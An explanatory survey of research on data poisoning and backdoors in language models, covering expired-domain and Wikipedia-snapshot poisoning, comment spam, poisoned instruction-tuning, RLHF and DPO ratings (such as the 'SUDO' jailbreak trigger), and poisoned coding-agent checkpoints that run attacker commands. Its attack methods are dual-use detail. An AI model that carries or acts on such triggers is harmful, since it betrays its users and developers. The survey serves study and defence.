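# Backdoors and data poisoning in large language models

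## What is training-data poisoning, and how can an outsider do it?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor (or trojan), a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a chosen word, phrase or string. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. For instance, a company might post praise of its own product across the web in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

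A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained in several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

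Different people can tamper with different stages of training. Anyone who can put text on a web page can try to poison pretraining data, though a crawler may not collect the text and a developer may not keep it. Fine-tuning examples come from a smaller group of employees, contractors and contributors to public collections, any of whom could slip in bad examples. The ratings used in RLHF come largely from paid annotators, who could rate dishonestly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that post-training data is usually private and safe, so its hypothetical attacker can poison only the pretraining text. That assumption is reasonable for a large company with its own data, but a small team that fine-tunes on examples downloaded from strangers is more exposed.

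Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their fixed sets of questions do not contain the trigger, so the planted behaviour never appears. To find the backdoor this way, a tester would have to guess the trigger. Hu and colleagues pretrained models on text of which 0.1% was poison, which taught the models to run an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. On five standard benchmarks, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the same model without poison. On a test set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples.

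For years, poisoning researchers assumed that the attacker could already change the training set and studied how much harm would follow. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could get bad data into a real dataset in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023; published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024). They described two ways that an attacker could do this with little money, no inside help and no knowledge beyond what the dataset's makers publish.

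### Expired domains: split-view poisoning

Many large datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the content found there. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it must download the images. Maintainers publish lists because storing and distributing the images would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems. But people may download the images years after the list was compiled. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content at a listed address during that time, so the downloader gets something different from what the maintainers saw.

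An attacker can do this without hacking anything. People rent domain names for limited periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and choose what later visitors to those addresses receive. The attacker can then replace an image with any other, while the caption stays the same because it is in the published list. The attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download the dataset, because the domain serves the replaced images for as long as the attacker keeps it.

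Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling and ranked those by images per dollar. For 60 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar list of about 750 million images. Expired domains held a larger share of the images in older lists, with 6.48% in PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, compared with 0.71% in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, domains holding 0.1% of its images were for sale for under 1,000 dollars, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

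Poisoning an old list matters only if people still download it. To check whether they do, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, about 15 million a month. Most of that traffic had nothing to do with training data, so they applied a strict filter. An internet address counted as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, contacted all six domains, and made at least half of its requests to them for images on the list. For Conceptual Captions (CC-3M), a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, this cut 2,401 visiting addresses a month to 64. Even with the filter, the team counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they answered all of them with an error message.

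To test what an attacker could gain from such a small share, the team simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten object names, such as "apple", they took 1,000 images on purchasable domains whose captions contained the word, and replaced them all with one unrelated picture, keeping the captions. They then trained a CLIP-type model, which learns to place an image and its caption close together in a shared space and can then label a new image by finding the nearest caption. Each target used 0.00025% of the dataset, and the trained model gave six of the ten pictures the attacker's label. A second version, meant to make an image filter flag harmless pictures as indecent, worked for nine out of ten pictures.

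The sample was small, with only ten targets. To save money, the team planted all twenty attacks in a single training run, so the dataset held up to 20,000 replaced images, or about 0.005%. Even that total is half of what 60 dollars would have bought, but the attacker needs images with the right captions and cannot just take the cheapest. The team budgeted 1,000 dollars for each version.

They also looked for signs that somebody had already done this, by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed since a dataset's release. They found one in CC-3M, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements on it. They found none in LAION-400M.

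A simple defence is for the maintainer to publish a cryptographic hash of each image in the list. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, so the downloader can discard any file whose hash doesn't match. After hearing from the team, the maintainers of six datasets published hashes: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

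Websites also change their images for harmless reasons, such as resizing or recompressing them. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A strict check therefore leaves only about a third of the dataset, and the check is optional for LAION-400M. Looser fingerprints that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image to match one.

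The conference's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it exposes no flaw in an established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of this kind in the past decade lacked those checks, and that three more such datasets had appeared without them after the paper first circulated. The reviewers are right that this limits the attack's novelty, but the reply seems to me to show that an outsider could have carried it out in 2023.

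### Wikipedia snapshots: frontrunning poisoning

All of those tests used image datasets. For language models, the relevant routes are Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Both distribute stored copies of text rather than lists of addresses, so an attacker's text has to be on the page when the copy is made.

An outsider can poison training data by editing Wikipedia, even though volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers periodic snapshots instead, which developers train on. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot reaches it. The edit stays in that snapshot even if moderators revert it five minutes later.

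The attacker has to predict that moment. English Wikipedia's snapshots start on the 1st and 20th of each month and take nearly a day. Several programs run in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes live statistics that reveal when a snapshot begins, and the programs keep almost the same pace every time. So, for any article:

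*predicted time = start of this snapshot + (time the previous snapshot reached the article − start of the previous snapshot)*

Wikimedia does not publish the time at which a snapshot reached each article, but an outsider can estimate it from the edit history. The time must fall between the last edit that the snapshot includes and the first one that it lacks. For a rarely edited article, those edits may be days apart, but the snapshot programs process articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. Carlini and colleagues used this method to estimate past times to within 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were right to within about 30 minutes.

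Then they needed to know how long a bad edit lasts. Making bad edits to find out would have been unethical, so they searched 18 months of Wikipedia's history for edits whose comments marked them as reversions, and assumed that each undid the edit just before it. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

An edit that comes too late misses the snapshot, and one that comes too early gives moderators time to remove it. If the attacker edits at the predicted time plus some adjustment *a*, the share of edits that end up in the snapshot is at least

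*A(a) = average over articles of (1 − chance of reversion before the snapshot) × (1 if the edit precedes the snapshot, 0 if not)*

For both factors, the team used the end of the time interval that was worse for the attacker. They tried many values of *a*, and the best gave 0.065, so they estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia.

I read that figure as the chance that one well-timed edit to an average article gets through. The team acknowledge that anyone trying to edit every article in a day would run into rate limits and bans. But someone who cares about a particular article can edit it more than once. The same calculation for 35 other languages gave shares from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. They also matter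 more because training sets for languages other than English rely more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first is for Wikimedia to copy articles in random order, which would protect about 89.5% of them from a malicious edit if vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to catch and the snapshot takes 24 hours. The second is to hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators catch about 50% of the bad edits they eventually revert within five minutes, and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the vandalism in a snapshot by a factor of five. Neither remedy does much to stop an attacker who picks neglected articles, returns under new accounts, or writes something false that looks fine to a human reader. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to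 the snapshots.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a small part of language models' training data. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset, while Common Crawl supplies 97%. Carlini and colleagues had few defenses to suggest for Common Crawl. There is no trusted original to compare a page with, no one moderates the whole web, and a page may change completely between crawls for innocent reasons. They suggested trusting only information that appears on many separate sites, but left the details to others.

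Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took up the attack on this larger target. Their attacker owns no websites and simply posts comments on other people's, with software to do it in bulk. The team estimated the chance that such a comment ends up in a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

*P(included) = P(the page takes comments) × P(the comment survives text extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)*

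They found comments on 3.4% of some 182,000 pages from a late-2025 crawl. When they replaced real comments with poison in their own copies of the pages, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the software that turns a web page into plain text. Only 5.5% of the poisoned pages then passed Dolma 3's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8%, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of what remained. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives an estimated 0.13% chance that a page could carry a planted comment into the training data. Pages with their original comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the poison had little effect on whether a page was removed.

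At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with that number of documents in 2025. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which commenting software could manage. They also note that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more text than all of Wikipedia contributes, though an attacker would have to try every page in the crawl to add that much text.

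The estimate is probably too high. The team posted nothing on live sites, so it doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. They also counted every page with comments as one where an attacker could post, although by their own breakdown only about 23% of such pages accept comments from people without an account. The estimate is also based on only one developer's filters. Still, the method can produce a negative result. When the team applied it to advertisements, another way to place text on strangers' pages, they found no usable text in more than a million ad slots, because ads load separately from the page.

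Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this step, the rewriting preserved 65.3% of plain claims that one brand is better than another, but only 6.7% of trigger strings and 1.2% of garbled text. This kind of rewriting therefore removes backdoor triggers made of odd strings of characters much more reliably than it removes propaganda.

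To see what the surviving poison does, they pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text with a small share of such claims, for example that Boeing is better than Airbus. The poison was meant to create a general bias, with no trigger. When it made up 0.1% of the training text, the rate at which the largest model preferred the attacker's brand rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. At 0.001%, the rate still reached 63.7%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations then removed most of the effect: the largest model fell to 54.0%, against 51.3% for an unpoisoned one. The smallest model kept about 40% of its bias, and the two largest kept under 15%. These models are tiny by current standards and a brand preference is a mild harm, so the result doesn't show how backdoors behave in general.

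As defences, the team suggest removing comments before training or filtering them separately, trusting pages with open comment forms less, and comparing successive crawls of a page to see what strangers have added. Website owners could also require a login to comment. WordPress, a publishing system, runs 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings would help a lot.

### Poisoning campaigns in 2026

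Carlini and colleagues found no real attack in 2022, but by 2026 people were openly trying to poison training data. In January, Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to an endless supply of corrupted data, including faulty code. It is unknown how much of this data any developer has trained on. According to TechRadar's August article *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, the wider movement hopes to feed future models so much bad material that they become less useful.

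The best-known success of the Reddit forum r/poisonai was against an AI search tool and did not involve training. Its members had made a running joke of the story that Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that in June the search engine's AI summaries included the false claim that President Trump had also died of rabies, after catching it from Vance. By August the forum had 46,000 followers, if it is the one that AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls r/poison. An AI search tool looks up web pages when a user asks a question and puts their text into the model's input. A false story can therefore reach the answer within hours without any change to the model, but it stops appearing once the pages are gone, whereas a model keeps what it learned in training.

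Commercial campaigns target the same weakness. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, described peptide sellers who spammed a biohacking forum to get their products into AI answers. Governments have more money to spend on such campaigns. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. An advertising firm had built the site, and the Israeli government had paid that firm nearly a million dollars through subcontractors. The column warns that such text will pass from search results into training data, where readers can no longer trace its source. This is plausible, given how well fluent claims survived in Graf and colleagues' simulations, but confirming it would require searching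 AI companies' training data, which outsiders can rarely see.

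## How can a few examples or false ratings plant a backdoor during fine-tuning?

A fine-tuning dataset is much smaller than a pretraining dataset, so a few bad examples make up a larger share of it. Outsiders have also supplied many of the examples. Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of tasks, accepts submissions from anyone, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, partly on prompts that users had typed into its website. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan et al., 2023) tested what an attacker could do by adding about a hundred examples to such a collection.

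Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, such as translating a sentence or deciding whether a review is positive. A model trained this way can often do tasks that were not in its training data. Wan and colleagues found that a backdoor can spread to new tasks too.

### Poison with true and false labels

Their first attack makes a model treat text as positive whenever it contains a trigger phrase. The team mostly used "James Bond", but a seller could use a product's name to make complaints look like praise. The simplest poison, called dirty-label, is a negative review that mentions James Bond and is labeled "positive". Anyone who reads the review can see that the label is wrong. Clean-label poison is limited to reviews that really are positive, so every label is correct. These reviews get past human checkers, and they still work if the developer replaces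 the attacker's labels.

The trouble with clean-label poison is that a model learns little about James Bond from a rave review, because the other words already explain the label. To find more useful examples, the team started from a much simpler model, a linear classifier, which gives each word or phrase a weight and adds up the weights:

*p(positive) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)*

Here *xᵢ* is the number of times phrase *i* appears, *wᵢ* is its weight, and σ turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error. For an example labelled positive, the loss is −log p(positive), and its gradient for the trigger's weight *w_T* is

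*∂L/∂w_T = −x_T × (1 − p(positive))*

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so *w_T* goes up. It goes up most when the trigger appears many times and the classifier expects the example to be negative. Wan and colleagues combined these two conditions in a score for each candidate example:

*φ(x) = Norm(count of the trigger in x) − Norm(p(positive))*

Norm rescales the candidates' values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The attacker can get p(positive) from any similar language model, without access to the victim's model.

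The paper illustrates the method with four sentences about James Bond, all labelled positive. Normalised over these four alone, their scores are:

| Gist of the sentence | Count | p(positive) | Norm(count) | Norm(p) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The characters were dull, but Bond rescued the film | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| The film somehow puts Bond together with Bond and Bond | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
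| Bond is a timeless story of love and loyalty | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| The new Bond film has all the usual Bond ingredients | 2 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

An attacker would pick the odd sentence with three Bonds first and the one about the usual ingredients next. The gradient formula gives the same order, and by that formula the sentence with three Bonds pushes the trigger's weight up about 29 times as hard as the one about love and loyalty. The team made its candidates by replacing people's names in existing datasets with the trigger, which produced such odd sentences. Many of the "positive" examples with the lowest p(positive) were mislabelled, and the team removed those by hand. For dirty-label poison, they looked for strongly negative sentences and changed the label.

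They then fine-tuned versions of Tk-Instruct, an open model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The training data came from ten datasets on sentiment or toxicity, with about 500 examples each. Five of the datasets included poisoned examples, so a hundred poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data. The team then inserted "James Bond" into negative examples from thirteen other datasets and counted how often the models classified them as positive.

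With 100 dirty-label examples, the 3-billion-parameter model got 92.8% of these wrong. With clean-label examples, the error rate was 55.6% for 100 examples and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The attack also gave a positive meaning to the phrase "this talentless actor".

The scoring formula was less important than these results might suggest, since it did not always beat picking dirty-label examples at random. The random examples did better on new sentiment datasets (83.8% against 69.2%), while the formula did better on new toxicity datasets (70.7% against 37.7%), which differ more from one another. Both methods averaged well below 92.8% in this comparison, and results varied between training runs.

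Larger models were easier to poison. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest model. Its error rate was already close to 100%, so the 11-billion-parameter model could hardly do worse.

### Why the poison has to be in many tasks

The second attack tries to make a model fail at any task when the trigger appears. Wan and colleagues poisoned some of 756 training tasks by replacing the correct answers with the trigger phrase, then tested the models on 119 tasks of kinds absent from the training data. The poisoned models often did not even repeat the phrase, and their answers averaged two characters, compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model.

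This attack worked only when the poison was in many tasks. The team kept the total at 756 poisoned examples and varied the number of tasks that contained them. With all the poison in two tasks, the trigger lowered test scores by an average of 10.6 points. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 points on the same inputs, because putting a new name into a text can make the reference answer wrong. With 18 tasks, the loss ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across training runs. With 36 tasks, it was always between 42.9 and 46.0. This is probably because a model can learn the bad answers in two tasks as a peculiarity of those tasks, whereas bad answers in dozens of tasks have only the trigger in common.

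In this attack, the largest model was the hardest to poison, losing 25.0 points on average compared with 36.9 for the smallest. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable therefore holds for only one of the two attacks.

Both experiments start with the poison already in the training set. Wan and colleagues point out that OpenAI used only a small fraction of the prompts people sent to InstructGPT, so an attacker's examples would probably have been left out.

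### False ratings in RLHF

Annotators in RLHF mostly judge answers instead of writing them, which gives a dishonest one less control over what the model learns to say. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether such an annotator could still plant a trigger that makes a model comply with any harmful request. They used the word "SUDO", after the command that gives a computer user administrator rights. The procedure they attacked has four steps:

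1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example conversations so that it answers like an assistant.
2. An annotator writes a prompt, the model produces two answers, and the annotator picks the less harmful one.
3. Developers train a reward model *r* on these choices. It gives each answer a number, and training minimises −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), which pushes the score of the chosen answer above that of the rejected one.
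4. The language model answers prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

The attack takes place in step 2. The dishonest annotator writes a harmful request, puts the trigger at the end, and picks the more harmful answer. If this works, the reward model learns two rules for a prompt *p*:

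*r(p, harmless answer) > r(p, harmful answer)*

*r(p + trigger, harmful answer) > r(p + trigger, harmless answer)*

The first rule keeps the model's ordinary behaviour safe, so the backdoor is hard to notice.

To simulate the attack, Rando and Tramèr took about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had published, added the trigger to some of the prompts, and swapped the ratings for those prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the original data scored the harmless answer higher in 73.3% of test pairs with the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) lowered this to 42.5%, while accuracy without the trigger stayed at 74.5%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, accuracy with the trigger was 27.2%, about what it would be if the model had reversed its judgements.

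The chat model was much harder to corrupt. At both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,000) were poisoned.

The attacker loses control in step 4, where the language model has no harmful answer to copy. It must produce one itself in response to a triggered prompt before the reward model can give that answer a high score. With little poison, few prompts contain the trigger and the reward model favours harmful answers by only a small margin, so harmful answers earn little extra reward during PPO. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates false ratings because it already has to cope with frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

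Rando and Tramèr found two ways to plant the backdoor with a poisoning rate of 3%. One was to poison only conversations about murder. The trigger then worked for requests about murder but carried over poorly to other harmful topics. The other was to run PPO over the prompts twice. Two passes at 3% include more triggered prompts than one pass at 5% but produced a weaker backdoor, so they concluded that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used in training.

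The attack requires an RLHF process in which the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, nobody checks the ratings, and steps 3 and 4 use the same prompts. Anthropic's published procedure had one annotator do both jobs and reused the prompts. A developer could make the attack harder by giving the two jobs to different people. Looking for harmful prompts would not help, because this kind of dataset is supposed to contain them. The simulation used answers that other models had written years earlier, and an annotator who could choose prompts to suit the model under attack might do better.

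Rando and Tramèr thought that reinforcement learning made the backdoor universal. When they used only supervised fine-tuning, the trigger did not work on new prompts, even with 5% or 10% poisoned data. Their conclusion now looks too broad, since Souly and colleagues later used supervised fine-tuning alone to make models comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared.

### Preference training without a reward model

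Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the rated pairs, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO might therefore be easier to poison, because it skips the step at which Rando and Tramèr's attack lost most of its effect.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that poisoning can be a real threat, at least when the attacker is well informed. They used the same Anthropic data and the same method of adding a trigger and swapping the ratings. When they chose pairs at random, they still had to poison 4% to 5% of them. They then trained a model on clean data, ranked all the pairs by how strongly that model separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, and poisoned the highest-ranked pairs. After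 five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of the pairs this way made Llama 2 7B about as harmful as poisoning 4% at random. GPT-4 rated the answers 3.42 and 3.43 on a five-point scale of harm.

An ordinary annotator could hardly carry out this attack, because it requires the whole dataset and a copy of the victim's model. The best pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with the best pairs for two other models. After two training passes instead of five, the 0.5% attack had almost no effect.

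Models also vary widely in how vulnerable they are to poisoning. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to poison 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. In 3% of the preference pairs, they edited the chosen answer to mention a target such as Tesla and added a trigger to the prompt. Averaged over four targets, the increase in how often a poisoned model mentioned the target, compared with a clean one, ranged from 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

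The choice of trigger could matter as much as the choice of model. Most of these tests used an everyday question, "What do you think?", as the trigger, which raised mentions of Tesla by only 5.6 points in Llama-3-8B. Using "SUDO" instead raised them by 96.6 points. A model that looks resistant in the main comparison may therefore be resistant only to an everyday trigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose linearly with the rate. This means the frequency itself rises slowly at first and then faster. By their formula for Llama-3-8B and Tesla, 0.5% poison only doubles the frequency, from about 0.06% of answers to 0.12%, while 3% poison brings it to about 4.5%. They nonetheless took the linear relationship as a sign that very little poison can change a model a lot.

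More worryingly, a model can respond to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data. In one experiment, every prompt stated the current year. Training pairs marked 2022 or 2023 were clean, while pairs marked 2024 or 2025 taught the model to be unhelpful. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when the prompt gave a year from 2020 to 2023, and 27 for 2024. It also scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year had appeared in training.

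*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) reported a much weaker effect from DPO. The trigger was any prompt about AI, which was supposed to make the model speak negatively about AI. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the share of new prompts on which the model did this rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Both models had still learned the preference, since they gave the negative answer a higher probability than the other answer on more than 98% of the poisoned training pairs.

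A possible reason is that DPO compares only the two answers in each pair. A model can rank the negative answer above the other while both remain improbable, so it will usually write something else. As with Rando and Tramèr's reward model, a model's ranking of answers is easier to corrupt than what it writes. Wu and colleagues ran each test only once, with a single pass through the data.

### Datasets and models from strangers

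Wu and colleagues got far better results with supervised fine-tuning. In the rest of their study, they examine why a developer would use the attacker's data at all, a practical question that earlier work had mostly left open. They answer that developers want higher benchmark scores and will download data that provides them. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker publishes a training set with 2% to 10% poison and leaves the benchmark alone. Fine-tuning on three such sets raised the scores of models with 3 and 4 billion parameters by 2.3 to 37.3 points. The backdoors worked on 91.7% to 100% of triggered inputs.

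The higher scores came from the clean examples, and adding more poisoned examples reduced them. But in a set of 10,000 tweets and other short texts, 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model label at least 99% of new texts about AI as negative. Wan and colleagues had used the same number three years earlier, in a set about half the size. Wu and colleagues did not test whether real developers would adopt their data.

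Some developers also train on paraphrases of a benchmark's test questions, whether or not they mean to cheat. To test this case, the team poisoned the questions and had three commercial language models rewrite them. Rewriting removed every trigger made of rare words, but the topic of AI survived in at least 99.6% of the examples. This agrees with Graf and colleagues' finding that rewriting web text destroys most trigger strings, and it shows that an attacker could get around that protection by using a topic as the trigger.

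A backdoor can do more damage when the model can act on a computer. *Trained to betray* (2026), a report by Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that report, measured how reliably a poisoned checkpoint can do this.

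In that study, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it for others to download. The trigger can be in any file that the agent reads, so the attacker never has to talk to the agent. When the trigger appears, the model issues a properly formed command, and the software around it runs it. Depending on the version, the command deletes the user's files, leaks everything the user types at the command line, or opens the computer to the attacker.

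The team tested models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on five public code repositories that were not in the training data. With one poisoned example for every four clean ones, the attack succeeded in 33% to 63% of trials. With one for every two, it succeeded in 84% to 95%. Only someone who controls the whole training run could use this much poison, so these results don't show what a few bad examples in someone else's dataset would do.

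The backdoor also depended on the models' written reasoning. The poisoned examples taught the models to note the trigger in their reasoning before acting on it. When the team left those notes out of the examples, the attack's success rate on the new repositories fell to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger one.

Planting the backdoor made both models worse at ordinary programming, so the team added a short round of reinforcement learning on normal tasks. The smaller model then scored 35.6% on a test of command-line work, compared with 31.0% for the original, so someone choosing between them on that test would have picked the one with the backdoor. The attack still succeeded in 96.2% of trials. The larger model still scored below its original version on both of the team's benchmarks.

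## Do larger models need more poison, and do backdoors survive later training?

A hundred poisoned examples can make up 2% of a fine-tuning dataset, but they would be a tiny share of the billions of words used in pretraining. Researchers who studied pretraining attacks therefore usually assumed the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text. If attackers do need a fixed percentage, large models are safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker has to write more poisoned text to reach that percentage.

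In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Three attacks used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat a private prompt, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favour a product or a false fact. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and it still clearly worked with only 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the second-lowest rate they tried.

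The team argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the tokens in the dataset they drew on and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an outsider could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. Multiplying the two gives about 0.28% of the dataset. The argument doesn't apply to a newer dataset such as Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller.

All five model sizes trained on the same amount of text, so 0.1% was the same amount of poison for each. The results therefore can't show whether the share or the absolute amount of poison matters.

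### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, gave larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents, so the poisoned share of the text fell as the models grew. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The team pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of how much text makes the best use of a given amount of computing. The smallest model therefore saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three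 times, producing 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that picks up the pattern writes gibberish whenever it meets the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

*perplexity = exp(−average of log p(token))*

Here *p(token)* is the probability of each token given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Fluent text has low perplexity because most of its words are fairly predictable, while random tokens have very high perplexity. The team had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which is enough to make the text noticeably garbled.

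With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, the increase was above 200 at every size. A chart in Anthropic's own account of the study shows an increase of about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished between about 355 and 460.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model:

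*250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens*

*420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% of the training text*

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's, but the attack worked no better on the smallest model. At the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues assumed, poisoning the largest model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 of these documents.

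The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each run. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, triggered text began to become incoherent after the model had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the training set contained 250 or 500 of them. The smallest model needed about 150 to 250.

It is uncertain how far this extends. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and 20 tokens per parameter is low for a finished model. The full training run for OLMo, the open model that Zhang and colleagues copied, used about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter at the 7-billion size. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text only fourfold within a single model size. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour than writing gibberish.

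### Other backdoors and fine-tuning

Gibberish is easy to teach, so Souly and colleagues also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, almost regardless of the rate.

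A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. The team found one exception: when they packed many poisoned examples into the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to adjust its weights in response to poison a certain number of times, so some of the poison in a crowded batch is wasted. An attacker whose documents are scattered across the web wouldn't have this problem.

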